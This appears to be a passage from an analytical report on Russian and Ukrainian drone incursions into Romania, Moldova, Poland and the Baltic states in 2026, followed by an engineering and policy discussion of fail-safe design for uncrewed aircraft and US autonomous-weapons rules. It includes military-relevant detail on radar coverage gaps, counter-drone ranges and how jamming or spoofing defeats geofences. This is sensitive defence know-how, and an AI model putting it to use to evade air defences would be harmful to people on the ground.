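Moldova's higher total does not prove that more drones crossed its border than Romania's, because the two countries count different things. Of Moldova's 81 incidents, 45 involved drones, 12 involved decoys, six involved missiles, 17 involved fragments of drones or missiles found on the ground, and one involved a balloon-like object. Romania's 2026 figure covers drones that entered its airspace or territorial waters, including a few Ukrainian ones.

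Other published figures for Romania seem to conflict mainly because they count different things. ABC News reported 50 cases since 2022 in which people found drones or fragments on Romanian territory. One drone can leave fragments in several places, and radar can miss a drone that people later find on the ground. The Kyiv Independent's figure of more than 40 incursions in the first half of 2026 is harder to explain, because the ministry had counted only about 19 by late July.

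Much of the rise in Moldova came in August 2026. Moloșniuc, in *Mai multe drone în august decât în tot anul 2025*, counted 17 incidents that month, nearly 40% of the year's total to 24 September. Moloșniuc wrote that this was more than in all of 2025, but the ministry's later figures also show 17 for 2025.

Novaya Gazeta Europe counted at least 24 drone incidents in the Baltic states. Journalists compiled that figure, so it is not directly comparable with the ministries' totals.

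In more than 50 of Moldova's incidents, objects crossed its airspace without reaching the ground. In another 17, objects or fragments fell without causing damage, and 13 ended in explosions. Moldova also temporarily closed its airspace more than ten times to protect airliners, so drones can disrupt flights even when they only pass through.

### Accident, indifference or probing

Russian drones may enter other countries because Russia loses control of them, because it doesn't care where some of them go, or because it sends them to test its neighbours. Different explanations could be true of different drones. Dumitrescu (2026) reports in *Russia intentionally sending drones to Republic of Moldova, president Maia Sandu says* that the Moldovan president thinks some enter by accident and others on purpose.

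The best evidence for accidents is the large number of Russian drones that flew into Belarus in late 2024, since Russia had little reason to probe its own ally's air defences. Lithuania's preliminary finding about the September drone also suggests an accident, and the finding is made more persuasive by Lithuania's lack of interest in excusing Russia.

Indifference would explain why Russia keeps attacking targets beside the border even though some of its drones predictably cross it. According to OSW, Russia carried out 78 strikes near the Romanian border by 25 September 2026, compared with 28 in all of 2025. That works out as

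2025: 9 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.32 incursions per strike

2026: 30 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.38 incursions per strike

At the 2025 rate, 78 strikes would have produced about 25 incursions. The ministry recorded 30, and chance could easily account for the difference. Incursions could therefore have tripled without Russia starting to aim drones at Romania, because it was attacking the neighbouring area nearly three times as often.

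IntelliNews argues that accidental spillover has become harder to believe as incidents have multiplied. The Romanian figures weaken that argument, at least for Romania, but they do not rule out a few deliberate flights, which could go unnoticed among the accidental ones during a large attack.

The Polish incursion of September 2025 is the strongest case for deliberate probing because of its size and depth. The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, thought Russia might also have used the drone over Romania four days later to test how European countries would respond. But Russia would learn something about radar coverage and reaction times even from an accidental incursion, so evidence that it did learn something doesn't show that it planned the flight.

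The drone that Romania shot down near Padina is similarly ambiguous. Its position some 200 kilometres inland might suggest a deliberate flight, but it had arrived from the Black Sea heading roughly west, as a drone attacking Ukraine's Danube ports from the sea might do. If it had lost its satellite signals and kept its heading, it could have ended up in that part of Romania.

Supporters of the probing theory also cite an explosive naval drone found on 20 August a few hundred metres from a Romanian gas platform. Ukraine said the drone was not its own. The location looks suspicious, but a drone may end up beside important infrastructure without anyone aiming it there. In June, a Ukrainian naval drone had blown up near an oil terminal in the Romanian port of Constanța. Ukraine admitted that drone was its own and said Russian jamming had knocked it off course.

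Ondřej Ditrych, an analyst at the EU Institute for Security Studies, told Euronews that some incursions are accidental but that Russia always exploits them. He also thinks Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones to frighten Europeans and weaken support for Ukraine. After the Galați strike, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, warned Europeans in a post that "the peaceful sleep is over". The post fits Ditrych's claim that Russia exploits incursions, but Medvedev could have written it even if the strike was an accident.

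Nobody has given good evidence that Ukraine wants its drones to hit the countries that support it. Ukraine has generally blamed Russian electronic warfare, and it has sometimes helped to identify the drones. After one of its naval drones turned up in Constanța, Romanian and Ukrainian officials were in direct contact within minutes. But jamming explains only part of the risk, because Ukraine chose to attack ports close to Finland and Estonia knowing that Russia would try to jam its drones.

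In July, Poland's government also considered whether Russia might launch captured Ukrainian drones at NATO countries and blame Ukraine. It has published no evidence that Russia has done this. Such an operation would be hard to recognise from debris alone because the drones would be Ukrainian.

NATO has held Russia responsible for the airspace violations in Poland and Romania while avoiding the question of intent. Its ambassadors said on 12 August that Russia "bears full responsibility" for them (Dumitrescu, 2026, *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace*). That position makes sense for protests and sanctions, because Russia started the war and chooses its targets. It is less useful for deciding whether to retaliate, since an accident and an attack call for different responses.

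Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem* predicts that this ambiguity will last, because ordinary military encounters, deliberate signals and civilian drone flights increasingly overlap. Publishing drones' flight tracks and stored routes could reduce the ambiguity in individual cases.

On the public evidence, most of the Russian drones that entered Romania, and probably Moldova, did so because Russia did not care whether they crossed the border, and jamming and damage determined which ones did. It is reasonable to suspect that Russia sent drones into Poland deliberately to probe defences, but Poland has not proved it.

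### Detecting the drones

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying drone from a radar on the ground until the drone is close. By the line-of-sight formula used earlier, a radar at ground level can detect a drone flying at 100 metres from only about 41 kilometres away. At 180 kilometres per hour, a drone covers that distance in less than 14 minutes. A radar on a hill or tower has a longer range, while woods and high ground can block its view and shorten it.

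This helps explain why Romania missed the drones that reached Bulgaria and the wood in mid-August. Latvia's defence minister, Raivis Melnis, has also acknowledged that his country has too few radars and counter-drone systems along its eastern border.

Bulgaria responded to the explosion near the pipeline by ordering mobile counter-drone systems with radar, cameras and jammers. These systems have an effective range of only about three to five kilometres. Even at five kilometres, each would cover about 79 square kilometres, so Bulgaria would need more than 1,400 to cover its roughly 111,000 square kilometres. They are practical for protecting a power station or an airport, but not a whole border.

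Romanian radar detected the drone that crashed at Grindu on 20 August at 2:23 a.m., nearly an hour before it entered Romania at 3:21. Two Spanish F-18s and a Romanian helicopter took off. The drone crashed three minutes after entering Romania, so the air force had only those three minutes to fire at it inside Romanian airspace, and better radar would not have given it more time.

NATO countries could gain time by shooting down drones over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request. The German Marshall Fund raised this option after the Galați strike, calling it a proportionate response. It would also involve allied aircraft directly in Ukraine's air defence, and Romania held its fire for years partly to avoid giving that impression.

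### Deciding whether to fire

Between May and September 2026, NATO fighters shot down at least eight drones over allied territory:

| Date in 2026 | Country | Fighter | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Estonia | Romanian F-16 | Suspected Ukrainian |
| 8 June | Latvia | French Rafale | Ukrainian |
| 24 to 26 July | Romania | Romanian F-16s | Three Russian |
| 14 August | Latvia | NATO jet | Ukrainian |
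| 16 August | Romania | Spanish F-18 | Apparently Russian |
| 15 September | Lithuania | Italian jet | Russian |

Three of the eight drones were apparently Ukrainian, so opening fire on a drone does not necessarily mean treating it as a Russian attack. A pilot or commander needs to know whether the drone threatens people below, and can determine who owns it later.

Legal changes were only part of what made these shootdowns possible. Romania had the legal power to shoot down drones for more than a year before using it. Iulian Chifu, a Romanian security analyst, told Kyiv Independent that governments feared that shooting down a drone would cause more damage than letting it leave or crash, and that Russia would treat them as parties to the war. Chifu thinks the Galați strike changed Romania's calculation. OSW also credits July's NATO summit in Ankara.

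Lithuania passed a similar law in September 2025, shortly after the incursion into Poland. But national law does not always decide who gives the order. In the June case over Latvia, NATO command made the final decision. Moldova is neutral and has no allied fighters to call on. *Moldova is investing in air defense against the Russian drones* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the country can track drones but cannot shoot them down.

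The Padina drone was a fairly easy target because it flew for 90 minutes and passed over empty farmland. Commanders have less choice when a drone appears close to a city. Authorising a shot early is useful because the military can still hold fire, as Poland's did in November when the drone turned away. The Americans chasing a runaway Reaper in 2009 had a similar reason to send their fighter before they knew they would need it.

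Shooting down a stray drone can be worth the money even when the missile costs far more than the drone. An F-16 may use a $400,000 missile on a $35,000 drone, but the missile's cost should be compared with the damage it prevents. If one drone in 50 would otherwise do $50 million of harm (both figures are invented), shooting one down prevents $1 million of harm on average. Federico Borsari, a security expert, also compares the cost of the missile with the damage prevented, though without these numbers. A country at peace has few drones to intercept, and any one of them could do a lot of damage.

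The objection is stronger if Russia sends hundreds of drones at once, because NATO could run short of missiles and aircraft. Interceptor drones such as the American Surveyor, which Poland uses, cost about $15,000 each. But the air power analyst Justin Bronk points out that fielding thousands of cheap short-range weapons along a whole border takes a lot of people and equipment. He favours arming fighter jets with cheaper rockets.

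### Warning the public

Drone alerts in Romania have become much more common. Interior minister Marian Neacșu said in November that 422 of the country's 466 alerts had come in 2026, according to *Romania reports 422 drone alerts in 2026 in major escalation* (2026). If incursions continued at the average rate of the first nine months of the year, Romania would have had about 36 by then, or roughly one for every 12 alerts. Some alerts may have covered the same drone in different places.

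Most of these alerts were probably justified, because the authorities have to warn people while a drone is still over Ukraine, before anyone can know whether it will cross the river. If they had waited for the Grindu drone to enter Romania, people would have had only three minutes to take cover. But people may start to ignore alerts if they hear a dozen for every drone that arrives.

The Baltic states also issue frequent early warnings. On 27 November, Latvia issued one for the Ludza area at 2:30 a.m., and about four hours later Estonia alerted six counties in the south-east. The Estonian alert followed a reported Ukrainian drone attack on Russia's Leningrad region. Such attacks give the Baltic states useful advance notice, since a drone that strays near the Gulf of Finland may reach them within minutes.

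## What the cases show about fail-safe design

A drone is fail-safe if its default behavior after a fault causes little harm. The table compares 15 of the cases on that basis.

| Case | What failed first | What the aircraft did by default | Safeguard left | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellcat, 1956 | Radio control equipment | Kept flying and turning | Armed aircraft | Ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert |
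| Global Hawk, 1999 | Coordination between test ranges | Ended its own flight | None | Crashed in restricted airspace |
| Predator near Balad, 2009 | Flight computer | Ended its own flight | None | Crashed without injuring anyone |
| Reaper, Afghanistan, 2009 | Satellite link | Flew on toward the border | Fighter | Hit a mountainside after a missile strike |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Control link | Flew on toward Washington | Second control station, then fighters | Landed undamaged |
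| RQ-170, 2011 | Disputed | Came down in Iran | Air strike, which commanders abandoned | Iran captured it |
| Reaper, Lake Ontario, 2013 | Navigation units | Rolled upside down | Launch crew | Crashed in the lake |
| Watchkeeper, 2014 | Touchdown detection | Pushed its nose down too early | None | Crashed on the runway |
| Predator, January 2016 | Flight computer | Headed for an unplanned waypoint | Muting the command link | Crashed |
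| Predator, March 2016 | Pilot's console | Flew its emergency mission | Second console | Crashed after the crew overrode the mission |
| Shadow, 2017 | Control link | Flew 623 miles | Automatic termination | Came down in a tree |
| Reaper, Kanoya, 2023 | Command link | Took off again | Crew resetting the throttle | Stalled when the link returned |
| Bayraktar TB2, 2023 | Unknown | Flew on over Kyiv | Ground air defences | Ukraine shot it down |
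| S-70, 2024 | Unknown | Flew across the front line | Escorting fighter | Russia shot it down |
| Gerbera, Lithuania, 2026 | Probably navigation | Flew on into Lithuania | NATO fighter | Italy shot it down |

Only the Fire Scout returned undamaged. The table overstates how often safeguards fail, because a drone that circles and regains its link rarely makes the news. In 11 of the 15 cases, the last safeguard was an action people had to take in time, such as resetting a lever or launching a fighter.

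### Backups that share parts with normal flight

A lost-link routine will probably fail if it relies on a computer or sensor that is already faulty, as the findings on the Predator of January 2016 and the Reaper over Lake Ontario suggest. A simpler backup could be more dependable. For example, a small separate computer with its own battery and attitude sensor could keep the wings level and fly a wide circle without knowing its position. It would still need working control surfaces, so it would not have saved the Predator that caught fire in 2015.

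On the Predator, such a backup would have paid for itself at up to roughly $80,000 per aircraft if it had prevented half of the crashes that began with a loss of control, before counting any harm on the ground. If one Class A crash in ten began that way, as estimated earlier, the Air Force had lost about 11 Predators to loss of control by 2014. At $4 million each, they cost $44 million, or about $160,000 for every Predator bought.

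That is a small budget for flight-safety equipment, so leaving out the backup may have been reasonable for a cheap aircraft over a war zone. At the same crash rates, a $16 million Reaper would justify spending four times as much.

### Testing the changes between modes

Several of these aircraft worked in each mode but failed when switching between modes. The Fire Scout's return routine had worked in a test, but a command reportedly arrived just before the routine began. At Kanoya, both the automatic takeoff and the pilot's controls worked, but the handover between them cut the engine to idle during a climb.

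Testing each mode separately misses faults that occur when an aircraft switches between modes. An aircraft with n modes has up to n(n − 1) possible changes between them, so six modes allow 30 changes and a seventh adds 12 more. Timing also matters, and testing each of the 30 changes at ten different moments takes 300 tests, compared with six to try each mode once. Some changes are impossible, and simulation makes the rest easier to test, but the number of tests still grows much faster than the number of modes.

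The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, addresses this problem only weakly. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), describes software as a set of operating states, with a "state transition matrix" that sets out how a system can move between them. If engineers change a weapon after its initial operational testing, each new or revised state "will undergo appropriate and tailored additional" testing, but changes to the matrix "may require whole system follow-on operational" testing. The Pentagon's test office makes both decisions. The cases in the table suggest that changes between states deserve at least as much testing as new states.

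Designers can also make the changes safer by having an aircraft that regains its link stay in its current mode until the pilot's levers match what it is doing. At Kanoya this would have kept the Reaper climbing at full power. Engineers proposed a similar check between consoles after the Nogales crash in 2006.

Such a check could lock out a crew that urgently needs control. One compromise is to show the mismatch clearly and let the crew override the check with a separate, deliberate action.

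### Choosing a default for each place

Circling is a good default when the link is likely to return and the ground below is empty. It keeps the aircraft near its last known position and gives the crew time to restore the link. But it uses up fuel, as it did for the Reaper that circled over water for two hours, and it is a poor choice over a city or an enemy's air defences.

Flying home saves the aircraft if its navigation works and the stored route is current. It is more dangerous when the route crosses a city or a border, or when jamming or spoofing may have caused the failure.

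An automatic landing can save an aircraft that is short of fuel, but it needs an accurate position and a clear runway. It can also help an enemy capture the aircraft. If the Iranian engineer's account of the RQ-170 is right, an automatic landing routine made the capture possible. A crash might be the better outcome for a spy plane over hostile territory, although the S-70's wreckage shows that a good deal can still be recovered afterward.

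Crashing at once suits an empty test range and is the worst choice over a town.

NATO's airworthiness standard for larger fixed-wing drones, STANAG 4671, calls for an emergency recovery capability, which can be a termination system, a recovery procedure or a combination of the two. It also calls for protection against accidental activation.

Since one flight can pass over several kinds of ground, planners should store a different default action for each leg. A drone leaving a coastal base might return if it is over its own country, circle if it is over the sea, and ditch if it is near an enemy coast. The drone then has to determine which leg it is on. If its position is unreliable, it can make a rough estimate from the time since takeoff, which false satellite signals cannot change provided the onboard clock doesn't rely on satellite time.

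### Termination that works only when wanted

The US range-safety standard described earlier is stricter about faults that could stop termination than about faults that could trigger it by accident. Extra receivers can protect against both, depending on how the designer combines them. Suppose that a receiver misses one real command in 100 and falsely triggers on one flight in 10,000 (invented figures), and that receivers fail independently:

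| Arrangement | Misses a real command | Triggers falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 flights |
| Two receivers, either can act | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 flights |
| Two receivers, both must agree | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 million flights |
| Three receivers, any two must agree | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 million flights |

Three receivers are much better than one in both respects, but they protect only against broken receivers. The signal from Nellis in 1999 was a valid command, so it could have triggered all three at once. The codes and the people who send commands have to protect against valid commands sent by mistake.

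The control station should also make the command hard to send accidentally. Arming the system and triggering it should take different physical actions, neither of which is part of ordinary keyboard work. On the Halyburton, one press of the space bar at the Fire Scout's control station was enough to start a countdown.

### Safeguards that need time

A second control station or a fighter is useful only if people can notice the problem, decide what to do and act in the time left. The Fire Scout's crew regained control with perhaps 35 minutes to spare, but the launch crews at Kanoya and over Lake Ontario had only seconds. Russia's fighter was already beside the S-70 but did not fire until the drone had crossed the front.

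Designers can give people more time to respond, even though they can't do much to speed up a phone call between two bases. A crew may have hours to recover an aircraft that climbs and circles after losing its link, but if it holds its last heading toward a border, they have only until it gets there.

The remaining safeguard should also still work after the first fault. A second console helps if the first has frozen, but not if the aircraft's radio has failed. A fighter can shoot down the drone without relying on that radio, but the drone is then lost.

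### Limits carried on board

Operators cannot call back an aircraft that has no control link, so any limit on where it flies has to be stored on board before launch. The usual method is a geofence, a stored boundary like those in the newer termination units described earlier. If the aircraft reaches the boundary, the software may turn it back or land it instead of terminating the flight.

The software has to act before the aircraft reaches the boundary. For a fence that turns the aircraft back, the margin is roughly

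position error + speed × reaction time + turning radius

The turning radius is v² ÷ (g × tan φ), where v is speed, g is acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. A drone flying at 50 metres per second (180 kilometres per hour) and banking 30 degrees has a turning radius of about 440 metres. Adding 10 metres for position error and 100 metres for a two-second reaction time gives a margin of about 550 metres in still air.

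Without satellite signals, position error accounts for most of the margin a geofence needs. The 10-kilometre drift estimated earlier for a 500-kilometre flight would increase that margin to about 10.5 kilometres. This would rule out attacks on Ukraine's Danube ports, which lie right beside Romania. Geofences can therefore reduce incursions only if the country launching the drones is willing to give up some targets.

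Spoofing is worse because the software may calculate that the aircraft is inside the fence when it is outside. A timer is a useful second limit because it doesn't rely on position data. Suppose a drone has a 900-kilometre route, which takes five hours at 180 kilometres per hour. If a timer stops the engine after five and a half hours, the drone can overshoot by only about 90 kilometres in still air, plus a short glide. A drone that missed Ust-Luga would then probably come down in the Gulf of Finland before it reached Finland.

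The timer could also bring the drone down short of its target, because a steady headwind of more than about 16 kilometres per hour would use up the extra half hour. Loading less fuel would have much the same effect as the timer without any electronics. Either method should also disarm the warhead, or the drone could come down just as dangerously somewhere else.

The US directive has required similar limits since 2023. Weapons must "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" that matches their operators' intentions. If they cannot, they must end the engagement "or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon without a link cannot obtain that input, so it must end the engagement.

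The previous version of the directive limited only the time. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, concluded from the change that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography". The rule limits attacks but does not explicitly limit where a malfunctioning aircraft may fly.

### Independent run-time monitors

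A run-time monitor is a small program that checks a more complicated one during flight and, if necessary, hands control to a simpler backup. A geofence checks only position, but a run-time monitor can also check such things as speed, bank angle, height and the commands going to the control surfaces.

```
 main sensors --> complex autopilot --+
                                      |
                                      v
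                                  [ switch ] --> control surfaces
                                   ^      ^
                                   |      |
 separate -----> monitor ----------+      |
 sensors  -----> simple backup -----------+
```

Engineers may be unable to test a complicated program in every situation that could arise. The monitor and the backup are much simpler, so engineers can test them more thoroughly. If both work, a mistake in the complicated program should end the mission without causing the loss of the aircraft.

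The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 30 metres per second. The backup takes one second to respond and then accelerates it upward at 5 metres per second squared. Before the descent stops, the aircraft loses

30 × 1 + 30² ÷ (2 × 5) = 120 metres

The monitor therefore has to act at least 120 metres above the lowest safe height. If it waits until the aircraft is at the lowest safe height, the backup will take over too late.

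A monitor can be much more sensitive than a termination system because its false alarms usually cost much less. In the earlier example, with drones worth $5 million, the more sensitive trigger was justified over empty land only if the average runaway did more than $30 million of harm. If a false alarm only interrupts a mission worth $50,000 (an invented figure), that threshold falls to $300,000.

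An autopilot's monitor needs its own sensors. Over Lake Ontario, a monitor that used the same attitude data as the autopilot could have received the same false reading and left the autopilot in control. The monitor also needs more than two sources to identify which one is wrong, as the 2017 Global Hawk crash showed.

Returning control to the main autopilot needs as much care as taking it away. If the monitor switches back as soon as the aircraft is level, a persistent fault will upset it again, and control may pass back and forth between the main autopilot and the backup until the aircraft crashes. It is usually safer for the backup to keep control until the crew has checked the aircraft, or until landing if there is no link.

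### What US rules require after a lost link

Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has chosen. The first version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers to ensure that such weapons on uncrewed platforms did not choose new targets for themselves "in the event of degraded or lost communications".

The 2023 version has no such clause, though the practical change may be small. The old clause was in a list of weapons exempt from a special review by senior officials. Because of that clause, a drone designed to start choosing its own targets after losing its link would have needed their approval. Such a drone still needs approval under the 2023 text, which exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system".

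The word "intended" leaves a gap because it does not cover a drone that was never meant to choose targets but starts doing so through a software fault. The old clause required designers to prevent that specific behaviour. The new text relies on a general duty to minimise failures, which are defined to include "communications degradation", "jamming" and "spoofing".

The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not require eliminating them. An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or things that commanders did not mean to attack. A drone that drifts over a border and crashes would probably not count unless it also fired a weapon.

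The 2012 text was broader on this point. Several passages required designers to guard against failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system", though elsewhere it specified loss of control to unauthorised parties. The 2023 text refers instead to unauthorised parties interfering with a system.

Both versions of the directive exclude unarmed platforms. At most six of the 15 aircraft in the table were American types that carried weapons, and the Global Hawk, Fire Scout, RQ-170 and Shadow were not among them. Range-safety and airworthiness rules are therefore more relevant to most runaway drones than the directive is.

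The wording also softened in 2023. Scharre notes that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would work as expected but now has to "provide sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "will" had replaced "shall", the word that signals a legal obligation. An unnamed Pentagon official told campaigners that this was not "an intentional change". The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

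The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered a further revision within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Just Security, a law and policy journal, still described the revision as pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

The memorandum requires national security agencies to adopt only AI that is controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Operators can do neither once an aircraft loses its link. The update could resolve this by allowing an onboard monitor to take the corrective action, or by requiring a link for some uses. It could also restore the 2012 clause, preferably worded to cover accidental as well as planned changes of mode.

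Rules also have to be followed. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. One of the AI principles in Directive 3000.09 is that people must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and lost-link accidents are among the hardest tests of that principle.

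### The case for more autonomy

One answer to lost links is to build aircraft that rely less on an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for aircraft that can plan a route, navigate without GPS and find a target by themselves. It says that drones depend on a continuous link to an operator and that when jamming or terrain cuts it, most of them become scrap that "falls out of the sky or drifts off course".

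This describes many small drones in Ukraine well, each flown by a pilot over a video link, but it fits the larger aircraft in the table less well. A Predator could normally fly home without its link, and most Gerans never had one. More autonomy would help a Geran if it included better navigation, but it would not have helped the Predator of January 2016 if the new software had run on the same failing computer.

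New software also brings new faults, and these can occur on flights where the link works perfectly. Suppose a flight has a chance L of losing its link, and the existing routine then fails with probability f. Better software reduces that probability to g, but causes a crash of its own on a fraction a of all flights. It prevents more crashes than it causes only if

a < L × (f − g)

Two invented examples show how much the answer depends on where the aircraft flies:

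| | Peacetime patrol | Heavy jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Flights that lose the link (L) | 10% | 80% |
| Old routine fails (f) | 0.1% | 25% |
| New routine fails (g) | 0.05% | 12.5% |
| Highest acceptable rate of new crashes (a) | 1 in 20,000 flights | 1 in 10 flights |

Even fairly unreliable software can be an improvement under heavy jamming, but on a peacetime patrol it has to be extremely reliable, which takes a long time to prove. To be 95% confident that a crash rate is below 1 in 20,000 flights, testers need about 60,000 flights without such a crash. At 20 hours a flight, that is 1.2 million hours, or about four years of flying by the whole Reaper fleet at its 2017 pace. Simulation can replace some of those flights, but only to the extent that it reproduces the relevant faults.

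The calculations include only crashes. Software that selects targets can also attack the wrong people, so autonomous targeting needs to pass a much stricter test than better navigation does. It makes sense to add autonomy to flying and navigation first.

CSIS also wants Directive 3000.09 to cover software that directs many drones at once, as well as the drones themselves. This makes sense for safety because a fault in shared software could send dozens of drones the wrong way together, while a broken flight computer loses only one. A second drone running the same software would not work as a backup because it would have the same fault.

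### The YFQ-42A crash

A YFQ-42A, one of the US Air Force's new combat drones, has already crashed because of a software fault. General Atomics first flew the type in August 2025 as a prototype for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing semi-autonomous jets to fight alongside crewed aircraft.

A YFQ-42A crashed at about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026 after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The company paused flight tests and said it was too early to speculate about the cause.

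Six weeks later, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the total loss of the aircraft to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company and the Air Force reviewed the accident together, and technical authorities approved a software change before flights resumed.

An autopilot needs the aircraft's correct weight and centre of gravity to fly safely. The lift from a wing grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft 20% heavier than the figure in its computer must fly about 10% faster to stay up at the same wing angle. The centre of gravity affects how strongly the nose responds to a command. If it is farther back than the computer's figure, a normal command to raise the nose can raise it too far. Shortly after takeoff, the aircraft has little height in which to recover.

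The announcement does not explain how large the error was, or whether the software received wrong figures or miscalculated from correct ones. It also does not mention a lost link or suggest that the software for combat decisions was at fault. The failure was in a basic function that crewed aircraft with autopilots also need, so it is weak evidence about the dangers of autonomy in combat.

This case is better evidence for independent checks. If an aircraft is 20% heavier than its computer assumes, it accelerates about 17% more slowly at the same thrust, ignoring drag and friction. A monitor could compare expected and measured acceleration during the takeoff run and stop the aircraft while it was still on the ground. That check would catch only an error in the weight. Ground crew could catch an error in the balance by comparing the load on each wheel with the autopilot's figures before takeoff.
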